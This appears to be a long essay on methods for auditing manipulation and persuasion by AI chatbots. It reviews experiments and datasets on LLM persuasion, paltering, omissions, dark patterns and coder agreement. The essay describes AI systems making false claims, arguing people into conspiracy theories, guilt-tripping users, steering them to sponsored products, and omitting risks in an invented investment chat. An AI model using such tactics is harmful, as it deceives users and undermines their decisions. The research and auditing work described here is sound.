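The best evidence suggests that people are persuaded mainly by information rather than by tricks that contain none, so this check may not catch most of what worries an auditor. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values or presenting a lot of facts and evidence.

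GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from more than 91,000 conversations. The number of claims in a conversation is its information density. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages from these conversations. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. All 198 messages were written by one version of GPT-4o, so these correlations may not hold for messages from the other models.

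Telling the model to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training.

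These percentages describe differences between conditions, not what changed any one person's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not vary the number of claims on its own, and an instruction to use facts may change a reply's tone and length too. But the same pattern appeared when they changed the model or its training, so the pattern is harder to dismiss.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy, a conversation contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or roughly six or seven inaccurate claims. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or roughly one inaccurate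 claim per conversation.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. An audit that only counted claims would still pass the most persuasive conversations, even though nearly a third of their claims were wrong.

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

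Costello and colleagues tested whether false beliefs are harder to argue for. In their experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false according to a fact-check. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The sizes of these two changes did not differ significantly. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results.

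Participants could not reliably distinguish evidence from claims that only resembled it. In the first experiment, 26.5% of the relevant claims made for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of those made against them. Yet people who heard the case for a theory rated the chatbot higher for telling them things they had not heard before (6.15 out of 10, against 5.14), and also rated its arguments as stronger. Nobody could have heard an invented fact before, so a speaker can score higher on a novelty check by making things up, unless the check also tests whether the claims are true.

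Hearers' ratings are not a dependable warning sign in the other direction either. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, the chatbots arguing against conspiracy theories got better overall ratings than those arguing for them.

Checking whether claims are true helps. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims for the theories that were false fell to 5.9%, and the average rise in belief fell to 4.55 points, about a third of what it had been. Part of the drop in persuasion came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. Arguments against the theories remained about as persuasive as before.

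But accurate claims could still mislead. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the averages for all conversations. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot can mention the suspicious details of an event and leave out their ordinary explanations, so that every claim passes a fact-check even though the conclusion is false.

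### Three facts out of six

A small calculation shows how far true statements can mislead. Suppose someone considering a used car thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a good buy. There are six independent, relevant facts. Three are favourable and each doubles the odds that the car is a good buy, while the other three are unfavourable and each halves the odds.

The odds start at 1 to 1. A seller who mentions only the three favourable facts raises them to 8 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2), a probability of 89%. Hearing the three unfavourable facts as well would have brought the buyer back to 1 to 1, or 50%. Everything the seller said was true, relevant and new. Admitting one drawback changes little, since the odds would still be 4 to 1, or 80%.

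The result depends on what the buyer expects. A buyer who knows that there are six facts and that this seller always mentions every favourable one can infer that the other three are unfavourable, and so stay at 50%. Real buyers rarely know how many facts there are, although they discount what salespeople tell them.

An auditor can't detect the omission from the transcript alone, because an honest seller would have said exactly the same thing if the three favourable facts were the only ones worth mentioning. The auditor also needs to know what else the seller could have said.

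### Finding what the persuader left out

Researchers avoid this problem by writing the facts themselves. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) uses 160 scenarios, each with three facts that favour a choice and three that count against it. Twelve models and model settings summarized the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once for an institution with a goal, such as enrolling more families in an insurance plan. One measure is the share of favourable facts a summary mentions minus the share of unfavourable facts it mentions. The car seller would score 1, and someone who mentioned all six facts would score 0.

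The models mentioned 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% when they had a goal, so a check for missing facts would have passed nearly all of their summaries. The goal mostly changed the order and the wording. In one summary, a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900". Two annotators who could see all six facts compared 50 pairs of summaries. They picked the summary written for the institution as the one giving too favourable an impression in 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the largest measured distortion, compared with 14% on the 25 pairs with the least.

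The low rate of omission may not carry over to ordinary chats. Giannouris and colleagues gave each model six short facts to summarize. An assistant in a conversation chooses from everything it has learned or can look up, without being given a list of the drawbacks.

Auditors who have the source material can start from it instead of from the reply. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to split the source material into single facts and weight each from 1 to 3 by how much it matters to the task. The model then scores how far the reply omitted, distorted, dodged or blurred each fact. The final index averages the four scores for each fact, then takes the weighted average across facts.

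This averaging can hide the serious omissions an auditor is looking for. Suppose the source contains three facts of the highest weight, and the reply completely omits one but treats the other two fairly. The omitted fact scores 1 for omission and 0 on the other three measures, for an average of 0.25. The index across all three facts is then only 0.08 out of 1. Reporting each serious omission separately avoids this problem.

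Source material is harder to find for real conversations. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses passages from company filings, and its annotators read them alongside evidence from enforcement cases. A company might truthfully attribute its growth to customer demand but leave out that it had also recorded sales too early. The passage looks normal to anyone who hasn't read the enforcement file. Someone auditing a conversation log can similarly check it against a fund's published record or a drug's leaflet. It is best to decide which facts matter before reading the conversations, because in hindsight almost any reply seems to have left something out.

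It also helps to record what kind of problem the coder found. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion (true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication). A fact-checker can find a fabrication, but finding an omission requires a list of the relevant facts, and finding a distortion requires a reader who has seen that list and can judge the overall impression the statements give.

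### Legitimate persuasion that adds no evidence

The criterion can also flag legitimate persuasion, because people can legitimately change someone's mind without telling them anything new. Suppose a user says they need their savings in 18 months for a deposit on a flat, and later plans to put the money into an account they can't touch for two years. An assistant that points out the conflict has only connected two things the user already knew. An assistant that reminds a user of an allergy they mentioned last week has added no new evidence either.

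Clarifications can also persuade without adding new evidence. A fund that loses 35% of its value has to grow by about 54% to recover, which takes roughly five years at 9% a year. Anyone who knows the two percentages could work this out, but few people do, and hearing it might reasonably change someone's mind. A coder who applied the criterion strictly would flag all three of these replies.

The obvious fix is to count reasons as well as facts, so that a sound argument or a useful reminder also satisfies the criterion. But coders then have to judge whether an argument is sound, which they can't look up. They can at least label each turn as a new fact, an inference, a reminder, a clarification or none of these. A label of "none of these" is only a reason to look more closely, because a friend who says "go on, you'll enjoy it" has given hardly any evidence and has done nothing wrong.

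### Taking the speaker's word for it

A recommendation can itself be evidence, even if the speaker gives no reasons. A patient who takes a drug because a good doctor recommended it is not being irrational. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the speaker would have been to make the same recommendation if it were wrong.

Suppose an honest adviser recommends a growth fund to 80% of the clients it suits and to 20% of those it doesn't. The recommendation is four times as likely if the fund suits the client, so a client who was 50% sure that it suits them should become 80% sure. Another adviser, who earns a commission, recommends the fund to everyone, possibly in exactly the same words. This recommendation gives no evidence that the fund suits the client, but a client who mistakes this adviser for an honest one will still become 80% sure.

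Accepting a factual claim in a chat also depends on trust, because people seldom look claims up while they are talking. Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever side the chatbot took. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, suggest that some of the persuasion that researchers credit to a chatbot's arguments may be deference to the machine's authority. They draw on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed its evidence because they thought the chatbot was gullible, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". These participants resisted persuasion, so their replies are better evidence that people's view of the source affects persuasion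 than that deference explains why others were persuaded.

Coders should label a bare recommendation as testimony instead of counting it as no evidence. They should also note any basis the speaker gives for it, such as "based on your age and income," which is a claim about how the assistant reached its advice and may be false.

### Whether withholding evidence is wrong

Finding an omission does not settle whether the speaker wronged anyone. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) considers a case that is as favourable to the speaker as possible. Anna sincerely holds a strong pro-choice view and gives Bob true, relevant reasons for it in a discussion about the ethics of abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her view, but she deliberately leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him. Bob has no compelling reason to expect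 her to do this.

Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it wrongs Bob. Bob did not agree to let Anna filter his evidence, and the tactic would stop working if she told him about it. She also replaces his judgement with her own on a question that is his to decide. There are three main objections:

- Advertisers use jingles and attractive models, and most people accept that. Breakey answers that people expect such things and can step back to think about them, whereas an omission affects the very thinking they would step back to do.
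- Bob could look for the facts himself. But he doesn't know that there is anything to look for, and lying is wrong even when the victim could have found out the truth.
- It matters that people hold true beliefs. Breakey allows that this might justify withholding evidence in rare emergencies, but not in ordinary life, and points out that the persuader may be mistaken about what is true.

The philosopher Stephen John applies the last objection to climate science. He argues that the public has an idealized picture of how scientists work, so openness about normal scientific practice can lead people to doubt that the planet is warming. Breakey replies that withholding this information fails to respect people because it treats their beliefs as instruments, and warns that they will trust scientists less if they find out. The warning is a prediction that could be wrong in a particular case, but the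 argument about respect does not depend on it.

Breakey also accepts many exceptions. People expect lawyers and salespeople to argue for one side. A speaker with little time may leave out the opposing case, and nobody has to mention evidence the hearer already knows. A scientist can ignore pseudoscience, and parents can choose what to teach young children. Doctors are harder to classify, because patients expect them both to recommend a treatment and to mention whatever a patient would find relevant.

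Breakey's definition of rational manipulation includes hiding a fact in the fine print to suppress it, but not merely giving the favourable facts more prominence. Most of the changes in the insurance summaries would therefore fall outside the definition. The boundary looks hard to defend, since a speaker can also suppress a fact through order and wording.

A transcript can show that the speaker left out a fact. Sometimes it also shows what the hearer had reason to expect, for example if an assistant called itself impartial. It doesn't show whether the speaker knew the fact or omitted it on purpose. If the speaker is an AI model, an auditor can ask the same model about the fact in a new conversation. A correct answer shows that the model could have mentioned the fact, but not why it didn't.

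### The two funds

The table applies the four steps to the invented conversation about the two funds.

| What the assistant said | Can someone check it? | Is it true? | Was it new to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steady fund returned an average of 5% a year | yes | yes | probably, since the user asked |
| The growth fund returned an average of 9% a year | yes | yes | probably, since the user asked |
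| The user should put more into the growth fund | no, it is a recommendation | – | yes, as testimony |
| People who wait to go for growth usually regret it | not as worded | unknown | unknown |
| The user feels behind their friends | only by asking the user | yes, according to the user | no |
| Going for growth is how to catch up | no, it is a prediction | unknown | unknown |

The conversation as a whole passes because the user received two true, relevant figures that were probably new, but the assistant's second reply fails on its own. It contains no checkable fact about risk, even though the user had just said that the growth fund sounded a lot riskier. Its claim about regret can't be tested without knowing how long people waited and what they are supposed to regret, though it sounds like a research finding. Coders should score each reply separately, particularly those that follow an objection.

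The published record shows that the growth fund lost 35% in its worst year, which the assistant didn't mention. If the auditor lists only the higher average return in favour of the growth fund and the 35% loss against it, the assistant scores 1 on the insurance study's measure, the same as the car seller. The user suspected that the fund was risky but gave no sign of knowing how much it could lose, so the exception for evidence the hearer already has does not apply. Shortage of time doesn't excuse the omission either, because the assistant could have stated the loss in one more sentence.

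The auditor also needs to consider what the user expected from an assistant on an investment platform. The omission is much harder to excuse if the chat window describes the assistant as a source of impartial guidance than if it introduces it as a sales assistant, which would give the user some reason to expect one-sided information. The introduction may not be in the log, so the auditor should ask the platform for a screenshot.

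## Checking for techniques that exploit biases and emotions

The assistant's second reply about the two funds gave the user no checkable fact about risk, yet the user changed their plan right after reading it. The reply instead predicted regret and reminded the user that they felt behind their friends. The next check looks for techniques like these, which are recognizable in the text and tend to exploit a bias or an emotion.

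The auditor needs a list of techniques, with a definition and an example of each. Coders read the conversation in order and label each of the persuader's turns with every technique that fits, or with "none". They also copy out the words that led them to each label, so that a second coder who disagrees can see the evidence for it. They have to read the user's turns too, because they can't tell that an assistant is exploiting a worry without seeing where the user mentioned it.

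A technique marked in a transcript is evidence of what the persuader did, but it doesn't show that the bias or emotion influenced the hearer, who may have ignored the technique.

### From mechanisms to a coding sheet

El-Sayed and colleagues reviewed research from several fields, held workshops with academics, and grouped the features that make an AI system persuasive under six mechanisms. They then ranked the mechanisms by how likely each is to damage the user's decision-making.

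| Mechanism | Some of its features | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | false expertise, posing as a human | higher |
| Manipulative strategies | fearmongering, gaslighting, threats, pressure to conform | higher |
| Anthropomorphism | saying "I" and "me", simulating feelings | intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | politeness, flattery, agreeing with the user | intermediate |
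| Alteration of the choice environment | defaults, anchoring, framing, cherry-picking | intermediate |
| Personalisation | remembering details, adapting to the user's views | lower |

Some features need to be removed from the map before coders can use it. Politeness is included because it builds rapport, which makes persuasion easier, but a coder who flagged every polite reply would flag nearly the whole log. Other features, such as gaze and tone of voice, don't exist in a typed conversation. The manipulative strategies come closest to a ready-made coding sheet, and Akbulut and colleagues later ran experiments with eight techniques of this kind.

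This map is the best overview of the lists that researchers now use, but the four best-known data sets took their labels from other sources. The lists only partly overlap. Gaslighting is on two of the five, and false scarcity is a separate label on only one. Two audits that report the share of replies with "manipulative techniques" may therefore have counted different things.

### What 80% agreement is worth

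Most studies of techniques report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two coders for chance, much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Suppose two coders read the same 100 dialogues, each flags 20, and they give the same answer on 80.

If the coders had flagged dialogues at random at these rates, both would have flagged about 4 (0.2 × 0.2) and both would have passed about 64 (0.8 × 0.8), for 68% agreement by chance. Their actual agreement was 12 percentage points higher, out of a possible 32, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

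To agree on 80 dialogues while flagging 20 each, the coders must have flagged the same 10 and passed the same 70. They therefore agreed on only a third of the 30 dialogues that at least one of them flagged. If each coder had flagged 50 dialogues and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.60.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a real example of this. It used judge models to check replies for sycophancy, defined there as being even slightly untruthful to reinforce what the user already believes. One judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with people on 89% of replies, but kappa was only 0.27. Sycophancy was rare in the data, so most of the agreement came from replies that neither had flagged. For harmful content, the same judge reached 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.90.

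*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) uses a common rule of thumb: a kappa above 0.60 is substantial agreement, and one above 0.80 is almost perfect. These thresholds don't indicate how many false accusations an auditor can tolerate.

### Four data sets

In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Their list of 11 techniques, which includes feigning innocence and playing the victim, draws on a popular psychology book about manipulative people. Three students labelled each dialogue. Their agreement on whether it contained any manipulation was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders.

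On dialogues where all three students had agreed, GPT-4 Turbo classified 66% correctly without examples and 72% with three examples. About 69% of those dialogues were manipulative, so flagging every dialogue would have been more accurate than using GPT-4 Turbo without examples. The model also flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that the students had unanimously judged non-manipulative, and the researchers noticed that it tended to misclassify swearing and general nastiness as manipulation. It was much worse at identifying specific techniques, and only about one in eighteen of its "playing the victim" labels was correct.

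GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, so its errors are weak evidence about current models. Using films as the source of dialogue is a more lasting problem. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) objects that films follow tropes and uses reality shows instead, where several people may be manipulating one another at once. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) collects 5,000 dialogues from web videos, with the hesitations and interruptions that scriptwriters leave out. Both are closer to everyday speech, but people on a reality show know they are being filmed, and neither source resembles a conversation in which a user asks an assistant about a pension.

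For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three language models write both sides of conversations between a chatbot and a user, on matters such as shopping, careers and referendums. Some prompts asked the chatbot to use one of seven manipulation tactics adapted from a list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Others asked it merely to be persuasive, or to be helpful. Annotators saw manipulation in about 84% of the conversations with a prompted tactic, 75% of the persuasive ones and 10% of the helpful ones.

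The 75% may be partly due to the definitions. Annotators found gaslighting in 56% of the persuasive conversations, far more often than any other tactic. Contro and colleagues define it as causing someone to doubt their own judgement and so rely more on the manipulator's advice. But a good counterargument also makes people doubt their judgement, and one from a doctor may well make a patient rely more on the doctor. Gaslighting in the ordinary sense, trying to make someone distrust their grip on reality, is much rarer.

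The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was manipulative at all, with an alpha of 0.61. For single tactics, alpha ranged from 0.59 for peer pressure down to 0.17 for "negging", which means making people feel bad about themselves and implying that compliance will help. Alpha can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same, so Contro and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement in such cases. For emotional blackmail, alpha was 0.24 and AC1 was 0.76. The two coders in the example above, whose kappa was 0.375, would have an AC1 of 0.71. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor should always publish the counts as well, such as "they agreed on 10 of the 30 that either flagged", because counts are harder to misread than any of these statistics.

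Of the models that Contro and colleagues tested as detectors, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, with an F1 score of 0.62 across the seven tactics and manipulation in general. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases found, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. Gemini scored 0.91 on manipulation in general, but a much smaller model trained on the data set beat it on five of the seven tactics. Gemini found 91% of the conversations that annotators had marked for stirring up fear, but fewer than half of its fear flags were right.

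Kran and colleagues study dark patterns, a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. They wrote or generated 660 prompts to bring out six such patterns in chatbots, including favouring the developer's own products and pretending to be a friend. In one prompt, a lonely user says they could really use a friend right now. The researchers collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models, and judges found the targeted pattern in 48% of the replies. This figure doesn't estimate how common dark patterns are in a log, because the prompts were designed to elicit them.

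A data set of single replies also can't contain techniques that take several turns, such as asking again after each refusal. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuSafety, a framework that simulates longer conversations, of up to 15 turns by default. One model tries to persuade another, which plays a person. A third model scores each conversation for 15 unethical strategies, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present. The strategies build on a 1995 article by the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis about how to sell a pseudoscience.

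Liu and colleagues report that reviewers confirmed 92.6% of the judge's scores. The reviewers could see those scores when deciding whether to accept them, which is a more lenient test than labeling from scratch, where people usually disagree more. The persuading model's instructions listed strategies and, in some experiments, the target's weaknesses, and advised the model to use them. The results therefore show what models will do under such instructions, not how often an ordinary assistant uses these strategies.

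| Data set | Source of the text | Labels | Human coders | Automatic detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | film scripts | 11 techniques, 5 vulnerabilities | three per dialogue, kappa 0.60 for any manipulation | 66% to 72% correct (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| ChatbotManip | conversations written by models | 7 tactics | alpha 0.61 for any manipulation, 0.17 to 0.59 by tactic | F1 of 0.62 across all labels (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
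| DarkBench | single replies to baited prompts | 6 dark patterns | three annotators, 1,680 examples | 86% to 89% match with people, kappa 0.70 to 0.75 |
| PersuSafety | two models in conversation | 15 strategies | two reviewers per score | reviewers accepted 92.6% of scores |

Results from 2026 suggest that agreement between coders depends heavily on whether somebody planted the techniques. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), the two lead authors coded 150 assistant turns from conversations with scripted dark patterns. They reached a kappa of 0.78 on whether a pattern was present and 0.77 on which one, and each flagged only 2 of the 99 neutral turns. Scripted patterns are probably clearer than those in real conversations, and these coders knew the categories well.

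Agreement was weaker in *CogManip* (2026), which compared a judge model's manipulation scores with human scores on 1,680 dialogues. The correlation was 0.459, even after the researchers adjusted for some annotators giving much more extreme scores than others, so one set of scores accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other. *CogManip* treats the correlation as strong evidence that the judge is reliable, because one that large would almost never arise by chance. An auditor could use such a judge to decide which conversations to read first, but not to accuse anyone.

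*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, found that switching to a different judge model changed three to five times as many labels as showing the judge 16 turns of conversation instead of 4. Auditors comparing this year's log with last year's should therefore relabel both with the same model.

### How the public sees the techniques

Ratings from other people can help when coders disagree about which techniques are manipulative. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 adults in the UK to rate 40 techniques on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 meant manipulation and 7 meant coercion. Giving logical reasons averaged 1.92, and making threats averaged 6.60.

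The researchers then used the ratings to divide the techniques into a persuasive group and a manipulative or coercive one. Raters classed making someone feel guilty as manipulative or coercive in 130 of 160 ratings. They classed reminding someone that an offer is scarce as persuasive in 106 of 154, although lists of manipulative tactics usually include scarcity. Ratings were split almost evenly for emotional pleas and nine other techniques, including promising rewards and mentioning what is socially normal.

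Participants also rated how well hidden the speaker's intentions would be. They rated friendliness and humour as the most covert techniques and threats as the least. This fits poorly with the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because people thought they would notice the techniques they considered most harmful.

An auditor can use these results to predict which labels users will contest, but not to settle whether a particular reply was manipulative. Muir and colleagues asked participants to imagine someone who wanted their money, their unpaid work or their help with a crime, and deliberately gave no further context. A person who imagines a thief making them feel guilty will judge the use of guilt more harshly than one who imagines a neglected grandmother doing it.

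In the same study, participants who scored highest on reactance, the tendency to resent attempts to influence them, rated the techniques as slightly more harmful and more covert than those who scored lowest. Coders who share a temperament could therefore agree with each other but still rate techniques differently from users.

### When fear, guilt and urgency are warranted

A doctor tells a patient with diabetes that he could lose his foot to an infected sore if he doesn't come in today. The doctor is appealing to fear and setting a deadline. If the infection is as bad as the doctor says, the patient ought to be frightened, and a calmer message might have been worse for him.

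El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes account of relevant emotions. They define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, which excludes the doctor's warning. The warning does fit the definition of fear enhancement given by Contro and colleagues, which is drawing attention to a feared consequence of not complying and intensifying that fear to make the target comply.

Coders can apply the second definition using only the text, but they will flag good doctors. The first is much closer to what people object to, but coders can't apply it without knowing how dangerous the sore is. They would also need outside facts to identify the 15 strategies of Liu and colleagues, which include "false" scarcity and "exaggerating" threats. Liu and colleagues have those facts because they wrote the scenarios. In one, an adviser sells a retirement plan with inflated projections, and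 the judge model receives a note that the projections are inflated. Without the note, the judge might not be able to distinguish this adviser from an honest one with a good record.

The facts are harder to find for some emotions than for others. Urgency is the easiest case, because the coder only has to check whether, for example, an offer really ends on Friday. For fear, the coder needs to know how likely the danger is and how bad it would be. Guilt is harder, because it is warranted only if the hearer has wronged someone or is about to, and the coder can't look that up in a public record. Suppose a user asks for help with an excuse to miss a daughter's concert for the third time. An assistant that mentions how she might feel is making the user feel guilty, perhaps rightly. A companion chatbot that says it will be lonely if the user logs off is also making the user feel guilty. But if AI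 systems have no emotions, as El-Sayed and colleagues hold, the chatbot won't be lonely and the user has no reason to feel guilty. A coder who flags the second reply but not the first is judging both what parents owe their children and whether machines have feelings.

In conversation, a persuader can't always tell someone about an amputation without frightening them. Some people would still object that a persuader should state the facts and let the emotions follow, which is a reasonable rule for a leaflet. The objection is stronger when a reply mentions only the frightening fact. Even fear in proportion to the danger can lead to a bad decision if it keeps the person from considering the treatment's side effects, so coders should consider the whole exchange and not just the alarming sentence.

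### The surgeon's choice of words

Framing is harder to judge than appeals to fear because both versions of the message are true. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, instead of saying that 10% die, is not necessarily exploiting a bias.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that many nudges, small changes to how someone presents a choice, work by giving people reasons. On this view, a frame can convey an implicit recommendation. For example, surgeons tend to talk about survival when they favor an operation and about deaths when they have doubts. A patient who becomes more willing after hearing about survival may therefore be responding to the surgeon's opinion, which deserves some weight.

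This is a good account of what happens between a patient and a trustworthy surgeon, but there are objections to extending it much further. An implicit recommendation is only as good as the person making it, and patients may respond in the same way to wording chosen by a hospital's marketing department. People also respond to cues that nobody could mistake for advice. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who saw 65 gave much higher estimates. That effect is anchoring, not framing, but it shows that some biases don't depend on recommendations. Levy can reply that the argument was never about every bias.

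The third objection is that a surgeon who favours the operation could say so. A patient can ask for the reasons behind an open recommendation, but is unlikely to ask why the surgeon said "survive". A surgeon who relies on the frame can also deny having recommended anything. So even if the frame gives the patient a reason, it may not be a fair way to give it.

Coders can reliably mark whether a reply gave the survival rate, the death rate or both. But every statement has to use some wording, and innocent speech often uses a single frame, so giving only one rate should count as a technique only with further evidence. Such evidence would exist if the user had asked about the risk of dying and the assistant answered with the survival rate. An assistant can remove most of the problem by giving both figures, which takes one extra clause.

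### A better question that coders answer less consistently

The auditor can ask whether a reply appeals to fear that is out of proportion to the facts, rather than whether it appeals to fear at all. This improves validity, because fair warnings no longer count as manipulation, but coders will agree with each other less often.

Suppose that, of 100 replies, 20 stir up fear without good grounds, 20 stir up fear with good grounds, and 60 contain nothing frightening. Coders who never make a mistake about whether a reply appeals to fear will all flag the same 40 replies. Kappa is then 1, but half of the flagged replies are fair warnings.

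Suppose the auditor now asks about proportion, and each coder judges 80% of the frightening replies correctly, with independent mistakes. Each coder flags 16 of the 20 unwarranted appeals and 4 of the 20 warranted ones. This means 80% of the flags are right instead of 50%, though each coder misses 4 unwarranted appeals. But two coders now agree on only 68% of the frightening replies (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and kappa over all 100 replies falls to 0.60. An auditor who picked the question with the higher kappa would therefore pick the worse one.

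Real coders showed a similar pattern in *IMPACTeen* (2026), a data set about influence among teenagers. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.414 on whether a text contained influence, 0.303 on how clear the speaker's intention was, 0.143 on how serious the consequences would be, and 0.914 on whether the target gave in. The last figure overstates their agreement, because annotators marked that question as too hard to assess about 2,000 times out of 5,100, which left mostly the clear cases.

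Giving annotators the facts may restore some of the lost agreement. For *What People Choose Not to Say*, two graduate students relabelled 100 samples of people withholding or distorting information. They had the full packet of evidence behind each sample and reached a kappa of 0.782. Nobody tested the same students without the packet, so the evidence is a plausible but unconfirmed reason for the high score.

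Splitting the question into steps also helps, because it shows where coders disagree. They can first write down the danger, deadline or duty that the reply mentions, then look up the evidence about it, and then decide whether the wording overstates it. If two coders disagree about the evidence, they can check it again. If they disagree only about the last step, the reply is probably a borderline case, and the auditor should report it as one. Coders must be able to answer "can't tell" at every step.

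### What coders would mark in the funds conversation

The assistant's first reply gives average returns and leaves out losses. A coder can mark this as a one-sided frame, but it is weak evidence on its own. The evidence becomes much stronger when the user objects that the growth fund sounds riskier and the assistant replies with a remark about regret rather than risk.

Most readers would sense something wrong in the remark about friends, but its label depends on which list is used. It doesn't meet Contro and colleagues' definition of peer pressure, because the assistant doesn't suggest that refusing will make the user look less worthy to their friends. Their definition of negging is closer, though the user felt behind before the assistant said anything. Under Liu and colleagues' list, the remark could be a manipulative emotional appeal, which covers playing on insecurities without giving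 accurate information. None of the six patterns in DarkBench clearly fits. Two careful coders might agree that the sentence is a problem and still choose different labels, which would lower their kappa. Broader categories reduce this problem. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) sorts 17 tactics into emotional, cognitive and social pressure, and the remark would fit under social pressure.

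The next step is to compare the feelings with the facts. The warning about people who wait for growth doesn't fit this user, who had already planned to put $400 into the growth fund.

Worry about starting late is reasonable, since money invested earlier has had longer to grow. But a coder can test the assistant's claim that going for growth is how to catch up. Suppose a friend put $1,000 into the user's original mix of funds five years ago, and both funds earn their average return every year. The friend now has about $1,377. If the friend keeps that mix and the user takes the assistant's advice, the user would catch up in about 29 years. The advice would earn the user an extra $12 in the first year. A coder could fairly mark the appeal as out of proportion, while noting that the result depends on an assumption about how the friends invested.

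Lists of techniques mostly describe feelings that a persuader stirs up, so coders can overlook a feeling that the persuader plays down. The assistant encouraged a worry that its advice would barely relieve and ignored the user's unease about risk, which was justified because the growth fund had once lost 35% in a year. The coding sheet should therefore include a question on whether any emotion is too weak for the facts, as well as too strong.

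## Checking whether the hearer's reasoning was bypassed

Coders can mark the warning about regret and the remark about friends in the funds conversation, but the user may have ignored both and changed the plan because 9% is more than 5%. An auditor who holds that persuasion is illegitimate when it bypasses the hearer's reason therefore needs evidence of how the hearer was thinking. The kind of evidence depends on what "bypass" means, and philosophers have used the word for at least four different things.

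### Four meanings of "bypassing reason"

An influence literally bypasses reason if it changes what someone does without any input from deliberation. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people almost certainly exaggerate its power. An auditor would have to show that the hearer's thinking made no difference, for instance that people acted on the message despite excellent reasons not to. This kind of influence is unlikely in chats, since text mostly affects people who read and understand it. None of the ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya bypasses reason so completely.

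An influence might also appeal to motives the hearer isn't aware of, which Eric Cave calls motive manipulation. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, discusses an example based on Cave's work in which someone who has grudgingly agreed to see a play triggers a companion's compulsion to check the stove, so that they turn back and miss the play. The evidence would be a mismatch between the motives a person reports and the motives that predict what they do. Finding this mismatch requires many choices by the same person, but a single conversation usually contains only one.

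On another reading, influence bypasses the hearer's reasoning when it escapes their notice, which is close to defining manipulation as hidden influence. Alan Strudler's version suggests testing whether the influence has its effect only because the hearer is unaware of how it works. The auditor therefore has to find out what the hearer noticed and whether noticing more would have changed the outcome.

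Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how often people notice that a chatbot is steering them. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book, and secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot was told to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to this chatbot reported any bias.

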